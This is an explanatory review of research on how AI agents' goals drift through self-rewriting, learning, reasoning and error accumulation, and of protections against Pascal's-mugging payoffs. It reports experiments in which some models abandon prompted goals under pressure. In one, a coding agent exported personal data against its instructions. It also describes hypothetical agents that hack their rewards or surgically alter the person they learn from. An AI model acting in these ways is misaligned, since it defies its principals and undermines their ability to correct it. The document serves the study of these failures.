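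The strength of the guarantee depends on u. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back within a few steps, so u is small. If a mistake kills the plants, even the expert can't undo it, and u may be as large as the number of steps that remain. The guarantee is then no better than the original T²ε.

For an agent that rewrites itself, the situations that matter include those in which it makes decisions about its later versions. Testing the first version shows how it handles the rewrites it is likely to consider, but the five-hundredth version may face choices that no earlier version did. A teacher would have to examine that version too and judge it by the original goal.

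### A one-in-a-million risk, a million times over

The errors so far were small but frequent. A program might instead make harmless rewrites nearly all the time and very occasionally corrupt its goal completely. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of doing this, the chance of at least one corruption in n rewrites is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 1% after 10,000 rewrites, 63% after a million and 99% after five million.

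This calculation has played a large part in the case for AI systems with provably stable goals. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) summarise the ideas behind what they call Friendly AI, meaning AI whose benevolent motivations survive its own improvements. They say that an AI may have to make a million changes in a row to its code, none of them catastrophic. They think strong guarantees may be possible because a computer chip runs code almost perfectly predictably. It may be possible to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, though not that its plans for the outside world will succeed.

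*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, states the requirement in terms of probability. The total risk of catastrophe should have no significant "conditionally independent component" for each self-modification. This means a rewrite shouldn't add its own separate risk, because such risks accumulate.

The post concludes that statistical tests are unsuitable for rewrites that could damage an agent's goals. A calculation for simple trials supports this. To be 95% confident that a type of rewrite fails less than once in a million times, someone would need about three million independent trials without a failure, under conditions similar to those in which the agent will use the rewrite. A mathematical proof doesn't have this problem, because if its axioms are true, it is as reliable for the millionth rewrite as for the first.

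### Do the failures have to be independent?

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent. If one-in-a-million failures were perfectly correlated, so that either every rewrite failed or none did, the chance of any failure in a million rewrites would still be one in a million. If no two rewrites could both fail, the chance would be 100%.

In all these cases, the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, as the blog post *Probability of failure high* (2015) explains. With three possible failures of 1% each, it is at most 3%, and if they are independent it is 2.97%. For a million rewrites, each with a one-in-a-million risk, the sum is 100%, so the limit is no help. The limit is useful when the chances shrink fast enough. If the first rewrite has a 1% chance of corrupting the goal and each later one is half as risky as the one before, the total chance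 of corruption can never exceed 2%, whether or not the failures are independent.

Slower improvement may not be enough. Suppose the first rewrite carries a 1% risk, the hundredth is a hundred times safer than the first, the thousandth a thousand times safer, and so on. The sum of the risks passes 14% after a million rewrites and keeps growing without limit. An agent might well become better at checking its code as it improves, but its code might also become harder to check.

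The risks could also be limited without a fixed schedule. Suppose someone could score an agent's reliability from 0, meaning that it has lost its goal for good, to 1. The agent makes a rewrite only if its expected score afterwards is at least as high as before. If it starts at 0.95, its expected score at any later time is at least 0.95. Since no score is above 1, there is at most a 5% chance that the agent has lost its goal for good by then. The agent could keep taking small risks indefinitely, as long as an expected gain in reliability balanced each one. Finding such a score and estimating it without bias would be difficult.

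Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because an agent will probably use the same procedure to check many of its rewrites. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this procedure has a flaw that lets one rewrite in 1,000 corrupt the goal, and a 90% chance that it is perfect. Each rewrite then has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting the goal. If the failures were independent, a corruption would be practically certain within a million rewrites. Because they all depend on the same flaw, the chance is only 10%. After 5,000 rewrites without a corruption, the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.07%. But such a record would be little or no evidence against a flaw that caused one corruption in a million rewrites, or one whose corruptions nobody could detect.

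Critics who object that the failures wouldn't be independent are therefore right about the 63%, but this doesn't defeat the argument for proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* recommends proof because it would replace a million separate risks with one shared risk, that the axioms are false. If that risk is 1%, it adds 1% to the total whether the agent rewrites itself once or a billion times. The post also acknowledges that its model is far from how a realistic AI would work. The model relies on logical proofs and lacks a satisfactory rule for agents that reason with probabilities.

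The argument does not show that an agent without such proofs is bound to lose its goal, because someone might find and repair the corruption. Suppose that after a corruption, each further rewrite has a one in 1,000 chance of restoring the original goal. Over a million rewrites, the chance of at least one corruption is still 63%, but the chance that the program's goal is corrupted at any given time is only about 0.1%. This assumes that the corruption leaves the means of repair intact. If it also affects the code the agent uses to recognise errors, the agent may classify the corrupted goal as correct and undo any attempt to fix it.

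The agent might also stop rewriting itself. An agent that knew about the one-in-a-million risk per rewrite, and would accept a 1% chance of losing its goal, could allow itself about 10,000 rewrites. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk from a misaligned AI, and align the improved version. An AI that can recognise the risk but can't yet align its successor has a reason not to improve itself. An AI that could improve itself before it could recognise the risk would have no reason to limit its rewrites. Salib accepts that some AIs could develop in this order, but thinks the safer orders are much more likely than the dangerous ones.

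## How do mistakes reach the goals of agents that learn, and what has been measured?

An agent that never rewrites its own code can still end up with a different goal, because learning also changes the agent. In Everitt and colleagues' model, learning leaves the goal intact because the utility function is stored separately and new observations affect only the agent's beliefs. Many real systems lack this separation. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and whatever it is disposed to pursue is encoded in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The same numbers encode its knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

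### Goals mixed in with everything else

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that storing a goal is easier than keeping it stable while an agent learns. Computers can check copies of a file against one another, so an error would be extremely unlikely to appear even over millions of years. They see a danger in learning because new experience could shift values held in habits and intuitions. That danger would not arise if an AI's goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, and they think it may be possible to build such an AI.

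Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish four ways in which an agent's effective goals can change:

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | The agent comes to value something new | Someone learns to like mushrooms |
| Representation drift | The agent's concepts change, so its goal covers different things | Someone decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection |
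| Motivation hacking | The agent edits its goal to make it easier to achieve | A program sets its own score to the maximum |
| Representation hacking | The agent alters its picture of the world so that the goal seems achieved | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of raising real ones |

An agent has to choose the two kinds of hacking, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does. Drift needs no such choice.

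People are prone to motivation drift because things that reliably predict a reward become rewarding themselves. People come to value money, for example, which saves them from working out how a banknote leads to a meal every time they see one. According to Herd and colleagues, predicting the full consequences of each action takes vastly more computing power than relying on a learned sense of what has led to reward before. So an agent with limited computing power has a reason to use shortcuts that can turn into new goals.

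The obvious remedy, fixing the agent's goals and making it work out the whole chain of consequences each time, makes representation drift more dangerous because the agent's behavior then depends entirely on how it interprets a fixed definition. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons may lose their faith and go on helping, because they have come to value helping for its own sake. An agent with a single fixed goal has no such backup if its understanding of that goal changes. Herd and colleagues conclude that each remedy for one kind of goal change makes another kind worse.

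Limited computing power pushes agents to take shortcuts, but those shortcuts don't have to become goals. The planning programs that Singh and Yee studied also take shortcuts, by storing estimates of how good each situation is. The programs keep these estimates separate from the payoffs, so if moist soil stopped helping the plants, the estimate for moist soil would fall. A shortcut becomes a goal only if the agent stops checking it against what it stood for, and whether that happens depends on how the agent is built.

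### When the words of a goal change their meaning

De Blanc's corridor, which turned out to have five squares instead of four, also shows how translating a goal into a new model of the world can go wrong. The translation consists of two tables of probabilities. One links each square in the new model to squares in the old model, and the other links them in the opposite direction. A good pair of tables lets either model reproduce the other's predictions. De Blanc's program started with random tables and made small improvements until it couldn't find any more. Different runs ended with different tables, so de Blanc used the best result from ten runs. The method is also too slow for large models, so a realistic agent would have to settle for an imperfect translation. An incomplete search is normally a mistake about means, but here it would directly change what the agent pursues.

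The goal in de Blanc's test was to stand at the right-hand end, and translation preserved it. The agent can see when it is at an end, so the ends are easy to match between models, but the middle squares all look the same. Suppose the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. With de Blanc's figures, translating that goal into the five-square model and back would leave a value of 0.86 on the third square and put 0.13 on the second. After ten round trips, the values would be 0.48 and 0.43, so the agent would hardly care which of the two squares it stood on.

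Although no sensible agent would switch back and forth between two models like this, an agent that adopted a series of new models could lose precision in the same way if it translated each time from the latest version of its goal. If it kept the original goal and model and always translated from those, it would have the error from only one translation.

### When a means becomes an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much damage an agent does if it gives a little credit to something that is only a means. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". It could describe a greenhouse like this:

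- **Growing.** The crop has a 1% chance of ripening each day, so it takes 100 days on average. These days score 0.
- **Drying.** The program has to dry the ripe crop for a day before harvesting it. Drying uses fuel, so it scores −1. The program can harvest the next day or keep drying.
- **Harvest.** This scores 20, and then the program replants.

A program that always harvests takes 102 days per crop on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a day. Now suppose it has picked up a wrong score for drying:

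| Score for a day of drying | Harvesting seems worth, per day | Drying forever seems worth, per day | What the program does | True result per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.186 | −1 | Harvests | 0.186 |
| 0 | 0.196 | 0 | Harvests | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.1 | Harvests | 0.186 |
| 0.3 | 0.199 | 0.3 | Dries forever | −1 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1 | Dries forever | −1 |

The error does no harm until the score for drying reaches about 0.2. Above that, the program never harvests again, which is the worst possible result in this example. If learning raised the score by 0.01 per update, the program would behave perfectly through 119 updates and stop harvesting at the 120th.

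Marklund and colleagues measure the mixture of means and ends with a number β between 0 and 1:

learned score = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

Here "reward" is what a state is worth in itself, and "value" also counts what it is likely to lead to. Drying has a low reward but a high value, because a harvest usually follows. In the greenhouse, a β of just over 0.06 is enough to make the program dry forever. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, where M is the score for a harvest and ε is the daily chance that the crop ripens, so it approaches zero as harvests become more valuable and rarer. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that any fixed amount of mixing leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

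The result depends on two features of the example. The program can't harvest often, whatever it does, and it can repeat the means, drying, without limit. If drying ended by itself after a day, a wrong score for it would do much less damage.

This confusion can come from a common way of training AI systems, in which people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and a program infers what they want. People often prefer the clip that leaves the agent in a better position, but the program usually assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps in this way, the program will learn the value of each state instead of its reward, even with unlimited data. The error lies in how the program interprets people's answers, which are accurate. With the numbers above, the agent would then dry forever as long as a harvest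 was worth more than about 1.01.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a 2017 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. After learning from people's comparisons of clips, the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

The agent on the ladder pursued the wrong goal because of a mistake during training, before it had made any decisions with the finished goal, so its goal didn't drift. For this mechanism to cause drift, an agent would have to keep learning its own rewards while it works and keep making the same kind of mistake.

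### Reasoning about the goal

An agent might also change its goal by reasoning about it. A language model that works on long projects needs to check whether each task still serves the larger purpose, such as whether fixing a function will help make the website load faster. But the same habit can lead it to reason about what the user's request is for, and why it follows requests at all. It can't look up the answers, because its goal isn't written in any file.

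An agent that reasons at length could reach a wrong conclusion and might act on it anyway. Similarly, a hunger striker needs food as much as anyone else but refuses it after deciding that a cause matters more. Long reasoning also leads an agent to consider situations unlike those in its training, such as what it would do if nobody could correct it, and good behaviour in ordinary situations may not carry over to these.

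On the other hand, developers train language models heavily to follow instructions, and a disposition that strong may survive any amount of reflection. Such a change also might not be an error. If an agent was mistaken about what it was built to pursue, a new view of its goal could be a correction. The experiments below don't settle this, because none of them gives a model much reason to reflect on where its goals come from.

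### Models given a goal and then pressed to drop it

Arike and colleagues put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's text, set the fund's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions. No stock was good for both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news articles and emails that favored the other goal but never told them to switch. The experimenters ran each test 20 times with different random events.

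The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that went to the right stocks fell below the share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9. With the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. But the drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that profit was the model's only goal and that it should ignore emissions. This suggests that much of the drift came from an unclear instruction. A fund manager who is told to maximize profits, and then hears investors complain about pollution, could reasonably think that the investors' wishes count.

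Another test more closely resembles a means becoming an end. The prompt told the model to pursue profit first, as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then to switch to that goal. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs. But in the hardest version, with 64 quarters of profit-seeking followed by pressure to continue, it often failed to sell the wrong stocks it already held, scoring 0.72 for this kind of drift.

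At the end of each run, the experimenters asked the model what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, even in the version where it kept the wrong stocks, so it probably left the job unfinished rather than adopting a new goal. GPT-4o mini named a mixed or wrong goal in most of its runs under pressure. Those answers are better evidence of a changed goal, although a model may just be describing its recent actions.

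Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause. Replacing the profit phase with a long stretch of meaningless text produced much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. In another test, the model did worse as more of its own past messages were replaced with random strings. They take this as suggestive evidence that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The test also can't distinguish a new goal from a breakdown, because a model that copies random strings can't trade at all and gets the maximum drift score.

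The most informative test removed the record of the profit phase but kept the portfolio and the system prompt. Drift then stopped increasing with the length of the profit phase. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the change was in the text the model was reading, and deleting that text was enough to undo it.

Small decision errors didn't cause this drift. The models were following the prompt during the profit phase, so the record that later misled them consisted mostly of correct decisions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) also note in *Technical Report*, an earlier version of the paper, that they tested only goals written in a prompt, not goals a model acquires in training.

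### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading test with seven more recent models or variants, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 quarters. GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

They then let each model take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had been running badly for 30 quarters. They gave it the full record of those decisions and ten quarters to correct the problem. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that write out their reasoning before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified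 the right goal but had trouble pursuing it.

Models also inherited a portfolio from a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had pursued an emissions goal for 32 quarters before the goal changed to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected it within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the inherited ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* counts this as goal drift because the prompt explicitly told them to use the whole budget. It looks more like poor execution, since a model that had adopted the wrong goal would have put its new money into the wrong stocks too.

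GPT-5-mini also drifted when the prompt didn't spell out that the budget included existing holdings. It recovered completely with the clearer prompt, so its apparent change of goal was a misunderstanding of the task.

When the experimenters edited the system prompt partway through to replace the profit goal with an environmental one, the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. This test measured something close to the opposite of drift, because the models that kept seeking profit were holding on to their original goal when they failed to follow their current instructions.

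The takeover test comes closest of the trading experiments to showing that mistakes can spread. GPT-4o-mini's bad decisions made later bad decisions more likely, even after a model that wouldn't have made them by itself took over. But the mistakes weren't small, because the new model inherited 30 quarters of them at once. The pressure to drift also continued after the takeover. A bad record had a quite different effect in a simulated emergency room where the goal was to see insured patients first, so the results may not generalize far.

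### Coding agents that side with their training

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to write passwords directly into the code to make testing easier. The code contained comments against this rule, some styled as a colleague's security review. In the reverse experiment, the rule favored security and the comments favored convenience. The researchers tested three such pairs of values and ran each experiment ten times.

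GPT-5 mini showed the clearest drift. Its rule was to make the code fast by skipping a repeated security check, and the comments argued for keeping the check. It broke the rule in 0% of runs at the start and 100% by the ninth task. A second language model checked the transcripts for deliberate violations and found the same rise. When the rule favored security, GPT-5 mini mostly followed it.

Saebo and colleagues attribute this to values the models acquired in training. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards security and privacy but hardly ever away from them. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes exported people's personal data against its instructions after encountering arguments in the code comments that the data would be more useful that way.

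Over time, these agents knowingly moved away from an instruction and towards something they already valued, so it isn't clear that any top-level goal changed. The comments may also have given them a good reason to depart from the instruction. According to one of the strongest, outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem and the old practice had to stop immediately. A human programmer would probably stop too if they believed this. The agent's mistake, if it made one, was to trust a comment that anyone with access to the code could have written.

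Some of the violations were ordinary errors. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left the passwords out of the code even when there were no comments against including them, and the second model detected no sign that these omissions were planned. Someone who looked only at the rising rate of violations could easily mistake these errors for a change of goal.

### Errors that lead to more errors

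*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's own small mistakes make it perform worse. The task leaves almost nothing to misunderstand. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

If every step had the same independent chance p of being right, and the model never corrected itself, it would have an even chance of getting through H steps without a mistake, where

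H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

With p = 0.99, H is 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is 693. But the models did worse than this formula predicts based on their accuracy in the first few steps, because p fell as they went on. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect record after 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

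A wrong total at one turn would make all later totals wrong too, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn only by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total. They also gave the models fake histories with different shares of wrong answers. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the model was somewhat less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text also matters. The researchers suggest that past mistakes lower accuracy because the models have learned to predict what comes next, and a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

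Earlier mistakes affected larger models as much as smaller ones, but didn't affect models that reasoned before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

This is the clearest evidence that small errors can lead a language model to make more errors. But a model with a bad history still seems to be trying to add up the numbers, since nothing in its behaviour suggests another aim. In the trading experiments, some models may have adopted a new goal, but small errors weren't the cause.

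*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) breaks such failures down further in tests on the same family of Qwen3 models. Each model had to process an item at every step and keep count of the steps. Inserting extra blocks of text into the history harmed the counting far more than the processing. An agent that loses count might stop too early or repeat a phase of its work, which could look from the outside like a loss of interest in the goal.

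### Random mistakes or a consistent wrong aim?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, carried out the Anthropic study that found less consistent errors after longer reasoning. They used a standard formula to separate consistent errors from random ones:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a bed of plants needs 10 litres of water. A program that always gives it 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A program that gives 8 or 12 at random has no bias and a variance of 4, so its mean squared error is also 4.

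They ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, at least 30 times on each question in tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. Errors varied more after longer reasoning. Hard questions need more reasoning, which alone could have explained this result, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors still varied more in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the short ones.

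Larger models became more consistent in their mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest ones they tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models got bigger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their reliability in getting there.

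These results show plain error and count against the idea that long reasoning by itself gives current models a stable new goal. But each run started afresh, so the study can't show whether errors would build up in an agent that keeps its memories. Hägele and colleagues expect that they would, since variance normally accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Averaging several attempts can reduce variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step to try again.

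The formula also gives only the share of error that comes from variance, so a very reliable model could have a large share and hardly any error. The tests had well-defined right answers, which the models' training probably rewarded correctly. Hägele and colleagues worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, as in the ladder example, bias would account for most of the error as models improve.

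### Repeated self-improvement

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift directly while a model improved its own work. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering, and let it revise its work on each task for up to 20 cycles. Quality scores rose by 18% in programming, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness.

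The drift index combines changes in the output's meaning (38% of the weight), statistical properties (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). It averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in each of the three subjects, below a warning level of 0.44. The index rose in the early cycles and levelled off after three to five.

The index measures how much the answers changed, not how much the goal changed. Correcting a wrong solution changes the output, so some "drift" is a sign of success. A model could also pursue a different goal while keeping its wording almost the same. Staying below the warning level is less impressive than it sounds, because the system stopped revising a task whenever the index went above that level. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the 20-cycle limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

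The results on truthfulness tasks are more worrying. Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 violations of their rules in these tasks, more than half of them fabrications, and none in programming or mathematics. Checking whether a fluent answer is true is much harder than checking whether a program runs, so revision may have favored answers that only sounded better. That would be selection by a flawed standard, much like the optimizer's curse, but it wouldn't show that the model had come to value fabrication.

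### Changes that last

Gong and colleagues distinguish improvements that affect only the current task from those that persist into later ones. Drift in a conversation disappears when someone clears the conversation record, but a change in an agent's weights, saved memories or stored instructions can remain.

There is good evidence that such lasting changes occur. Pu and colleagues cite findings that a model's safety can be weakened by further training, even on harmless examples, and by accumulated experience. A model can also pick up another model's traits by training on text the other model wrote, even if the text never mentions those traits.

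The rewriting agent in the Hyperagents experiment correctly learned a lesson from bad feedback, and its later versions inherited a harmful instruction to skip a security check. That instruction was about how to do the work. It could have become part of a changed goal if the agent had come to value skipping the check for its own sake, but the experiment doesn't show that.

Gong and colleagues define "intent drift" as a series of updates that shifts an agent's priorities away from its intended goals. They say existing studies of altered behaviour don't establish it by themselves. To establish it, researchers would have to follow an agent through many updates and find out which change led to which. Finding the same fault in several later versions isn't enough, because each might have learned it separately from the same bad data.

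## Would protection against extreme payoffs be enough?

The errors discussed so far had ordinary stakes, such as a day's watering or a single harvest. An agent that maximizes expected utility can also let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh everything else in its calculations. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several protections against this. If small errors shifted an agent's goals only when the payoffs were extreme, these protections would also prevent goal drift.

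### A tiny chance of an enormous payoff

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who offers Blaise Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. If he hands it over, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). His expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days for giving up one, so he hands over the wallet. Being more sceptical wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the mugger could have raised the offer. If Pascal had put the chance at 10⁻³⁰, an offer of 10³² days would have given the same expected gain.

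Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, named the problem and posed it for an AI. Suppose the AI uses a formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability. A short description can still refer to a huge number. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. If adding the second arrow lengthens a claim's description by eight bits, the claim becomes 256 times less probable, but its payoff grows about 280 billion times, so the expected payoff rises about a billionfold. Yudkowsky worried that tiny differences between such small probabilities would determine everything the AI did.

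This could happen to an agent that makes no mistakes. Suppose the greenhouse program tends 50 plants and values every healthy plant equally, without limit. A stranger promises to grow 10¹⁸ plants elsewhere if the program hands over control of its code. If the promise has a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being kept, the offer is worth 100 plants, so the program accepts, and the stranger can then give it any goal. Theorem 16 allows this, since the program gives up its goal for the sake of that goal. The program would also be very sensitive to errors, because an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in its estimate of that chance would change the value it assigns to the offer by 100 plants.

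### When an agent is still learning its goal

Armstrong's *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* shows how the same arithmetic can change what an agent pursues even when nobody makes it an offer. In his example, an AI is learning what a person wants from their behaviour, but it could also perform brain surgery that would make the person behave however it chose. The sensible view is that the surgery would override the person's real wishes. But the new behaviour would also fit two other explanations. The person may always have wanted to behave this way if they had the surgery, or the surgery may have overridden their wishes and, by coincidence, produced exactly the behaviour they wanted. A careful reasoner gives these two explanations a small combined probability, ε, instead of ruling them out.

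Let V* be the most the AI can expect to achieve for the person's ordinary goal. Let Ω be the most it could expect to achieve after the surgery if it were free to choose which goal the person then pursued. In slightly simplified form, the AI will operate if

Ωε > V*.

If V* is 100 and ε is one in a million, any goal worth more than 100 million is enough. The AI is still instructed to do what the person wants, but it now pursues a goal it selected for its high score. It has also changed the person who could have corrected it.

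The size of Ω depends on which goals the AI considers possible. Armstrong suggests dividing the score for each goal by the most the AI could achieve for it, so that no goal can be worth more than 1. The surgery would then be worth at most ε. But Armstrong doubts that doing this once, at the start, would always work. Suppose the AI can at first achieve 100 for either of two goals, and later finds a way to achieve 10 billion for the unlikely one. If it still divides by 100, that goal is now worth 100 million, or 100 after multiplying by ε, compared with 1 for the likely goal. The AI could rescale the goals again, but this would change how it trades one off against the other, and it might abandon plans it had already begun.

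### Limiting how much an outcome can be worth

The most direct protection is an upper limit on utility. Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of an agent that values no outcome at more than 20 billion. It will hand over $20 only if the chance of a payoff that size is better than one in a billion, and the mugger can't make the offer more attractive by promising more.

Someone has to choose the limit. If it is too high, the agent is still open to some muggings, but if it is too low, the agent may reach it and stop caring what happens next. Gwern imagines an agent that lives happily for a million years and then starves, because it has reached its limit and every action is equally worthless to it.

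Letting utility approach a limit gradually avoids the sudden stop but distorts choices near the limit. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) compare two bets on a coin. Both give happy years on heads and about an hour of misery on tails. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years, while the other gives 10⁸⁰ but adds one second of misery. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close to the limit, an agent could reject the bet with 10⁸⁰ years to avoid the extra second of misery.

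An agent near its limit may also care more about unlikely disasters than about ordinary improvements. Suppose a program runs many greenhouses, and its utility for x healthy plants is 1 − 2^(−x/1000). Its records show 10,000 healthy plants, which gives it a utility of 0.999, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the records are false and it has none. It can choose an action that adds 1,000 plants only if the records are right, or one that adds 1,000 only if they are false. The first raises its expected utility by 0.00049 and the second by 0.0005, so it chooses the second even though the records are almost certainly right.

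### Doubting claims of vast influence

Another protection leaves utility unlimited but makes the agent more sceptical of larger claims. Gwern describes the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that, because very few people can decide the fate of 10¹⁸ others, the chance that you are one of them should start at about one in 10¹⁸. The expected payoff then stays at about 1, however large the promise.

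This rule can make an agent too pessimistic about real opportunities. Gwern points out that slowing global warming could affect everyone who lives over the coming centuries. Under Hanson's rule, we should start by assuming that our chance of having that effect is one in hundreds of billions or less. The rule also depends on influence being rare, which may be false in an infinite universe.

A much harsher penalty would make the agent ignore evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a follow-up post, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, then snaps their fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. An agent whose initial probability was small enough would still have to believe the offer was bogus. With Hanson's milder penalty, the agent does respond to evidence, but perhaps too readily. If the stranger's performance makes the claim 1,000 times more likely, the expected benefit rises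 from about one life to about 1,000, and paying the $5 looks well worth it.

A penalty of this kind could harm an agent that rewrites itself. A program writing code that a million later versions will inherit has vast influence. If its prior makes it doubt this, it will take too little care over the decisions that matter most for keeping its goal.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, maximizing expected utility can make people very likely to end up poor and close to death for no good reason. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a similar rule in 1714.

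The simplest version of the rule fails when every outcome is unlikely. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large number. If the maximum is $998, each of the 1,000 possible results has a one in 1,000 chance. The average prize is $498.50, but someone who ignores every chance below one in 500 would ignore all the possible results.

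Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. The agent sets aside the very best and very worst results, up to a fixed total probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. This handles Pruss's game, but the cutoff is still abrupt. Saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. A negligible error in the agent's probabilities could therefore lead it to ignore an enormous payoff or devote itself to pursuing one.

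Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that excluding a possibility affects every choice where that possibility is relevant. For example, an agent that gives a possibility zero probability won't accept any bet on it. If the greenhouse program treated the chance of a flaw in its checking code as zero, it would have no reason to pay even a little for a test that could find one.

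### Why every protection has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas prove that some cost is unavoidable. In their story, you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades. Each one multiplies the number of years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999:

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
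| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but if you accept all of them, you will almost certainly die that night. Any theory of how to value such prospects must be at least one of the following:

- **Reckless.** It recommends giving up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
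- **Timid.** At some point, it allows you to refuse a vastly larger payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitive.** It can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof generalizes the story. If a theory isn't timid, a larger payoff can always compensate for a slight drop in probability. A series of slight drops leads from certainty to a chance as small as you like. If the theory is also transitive, the last deal must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

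Bounded utility and tail discounting are both timid. Hanson's penalty doesn't avoid the choice, because it changes the probabilities an agent assigns without settling how the agent should act on them.

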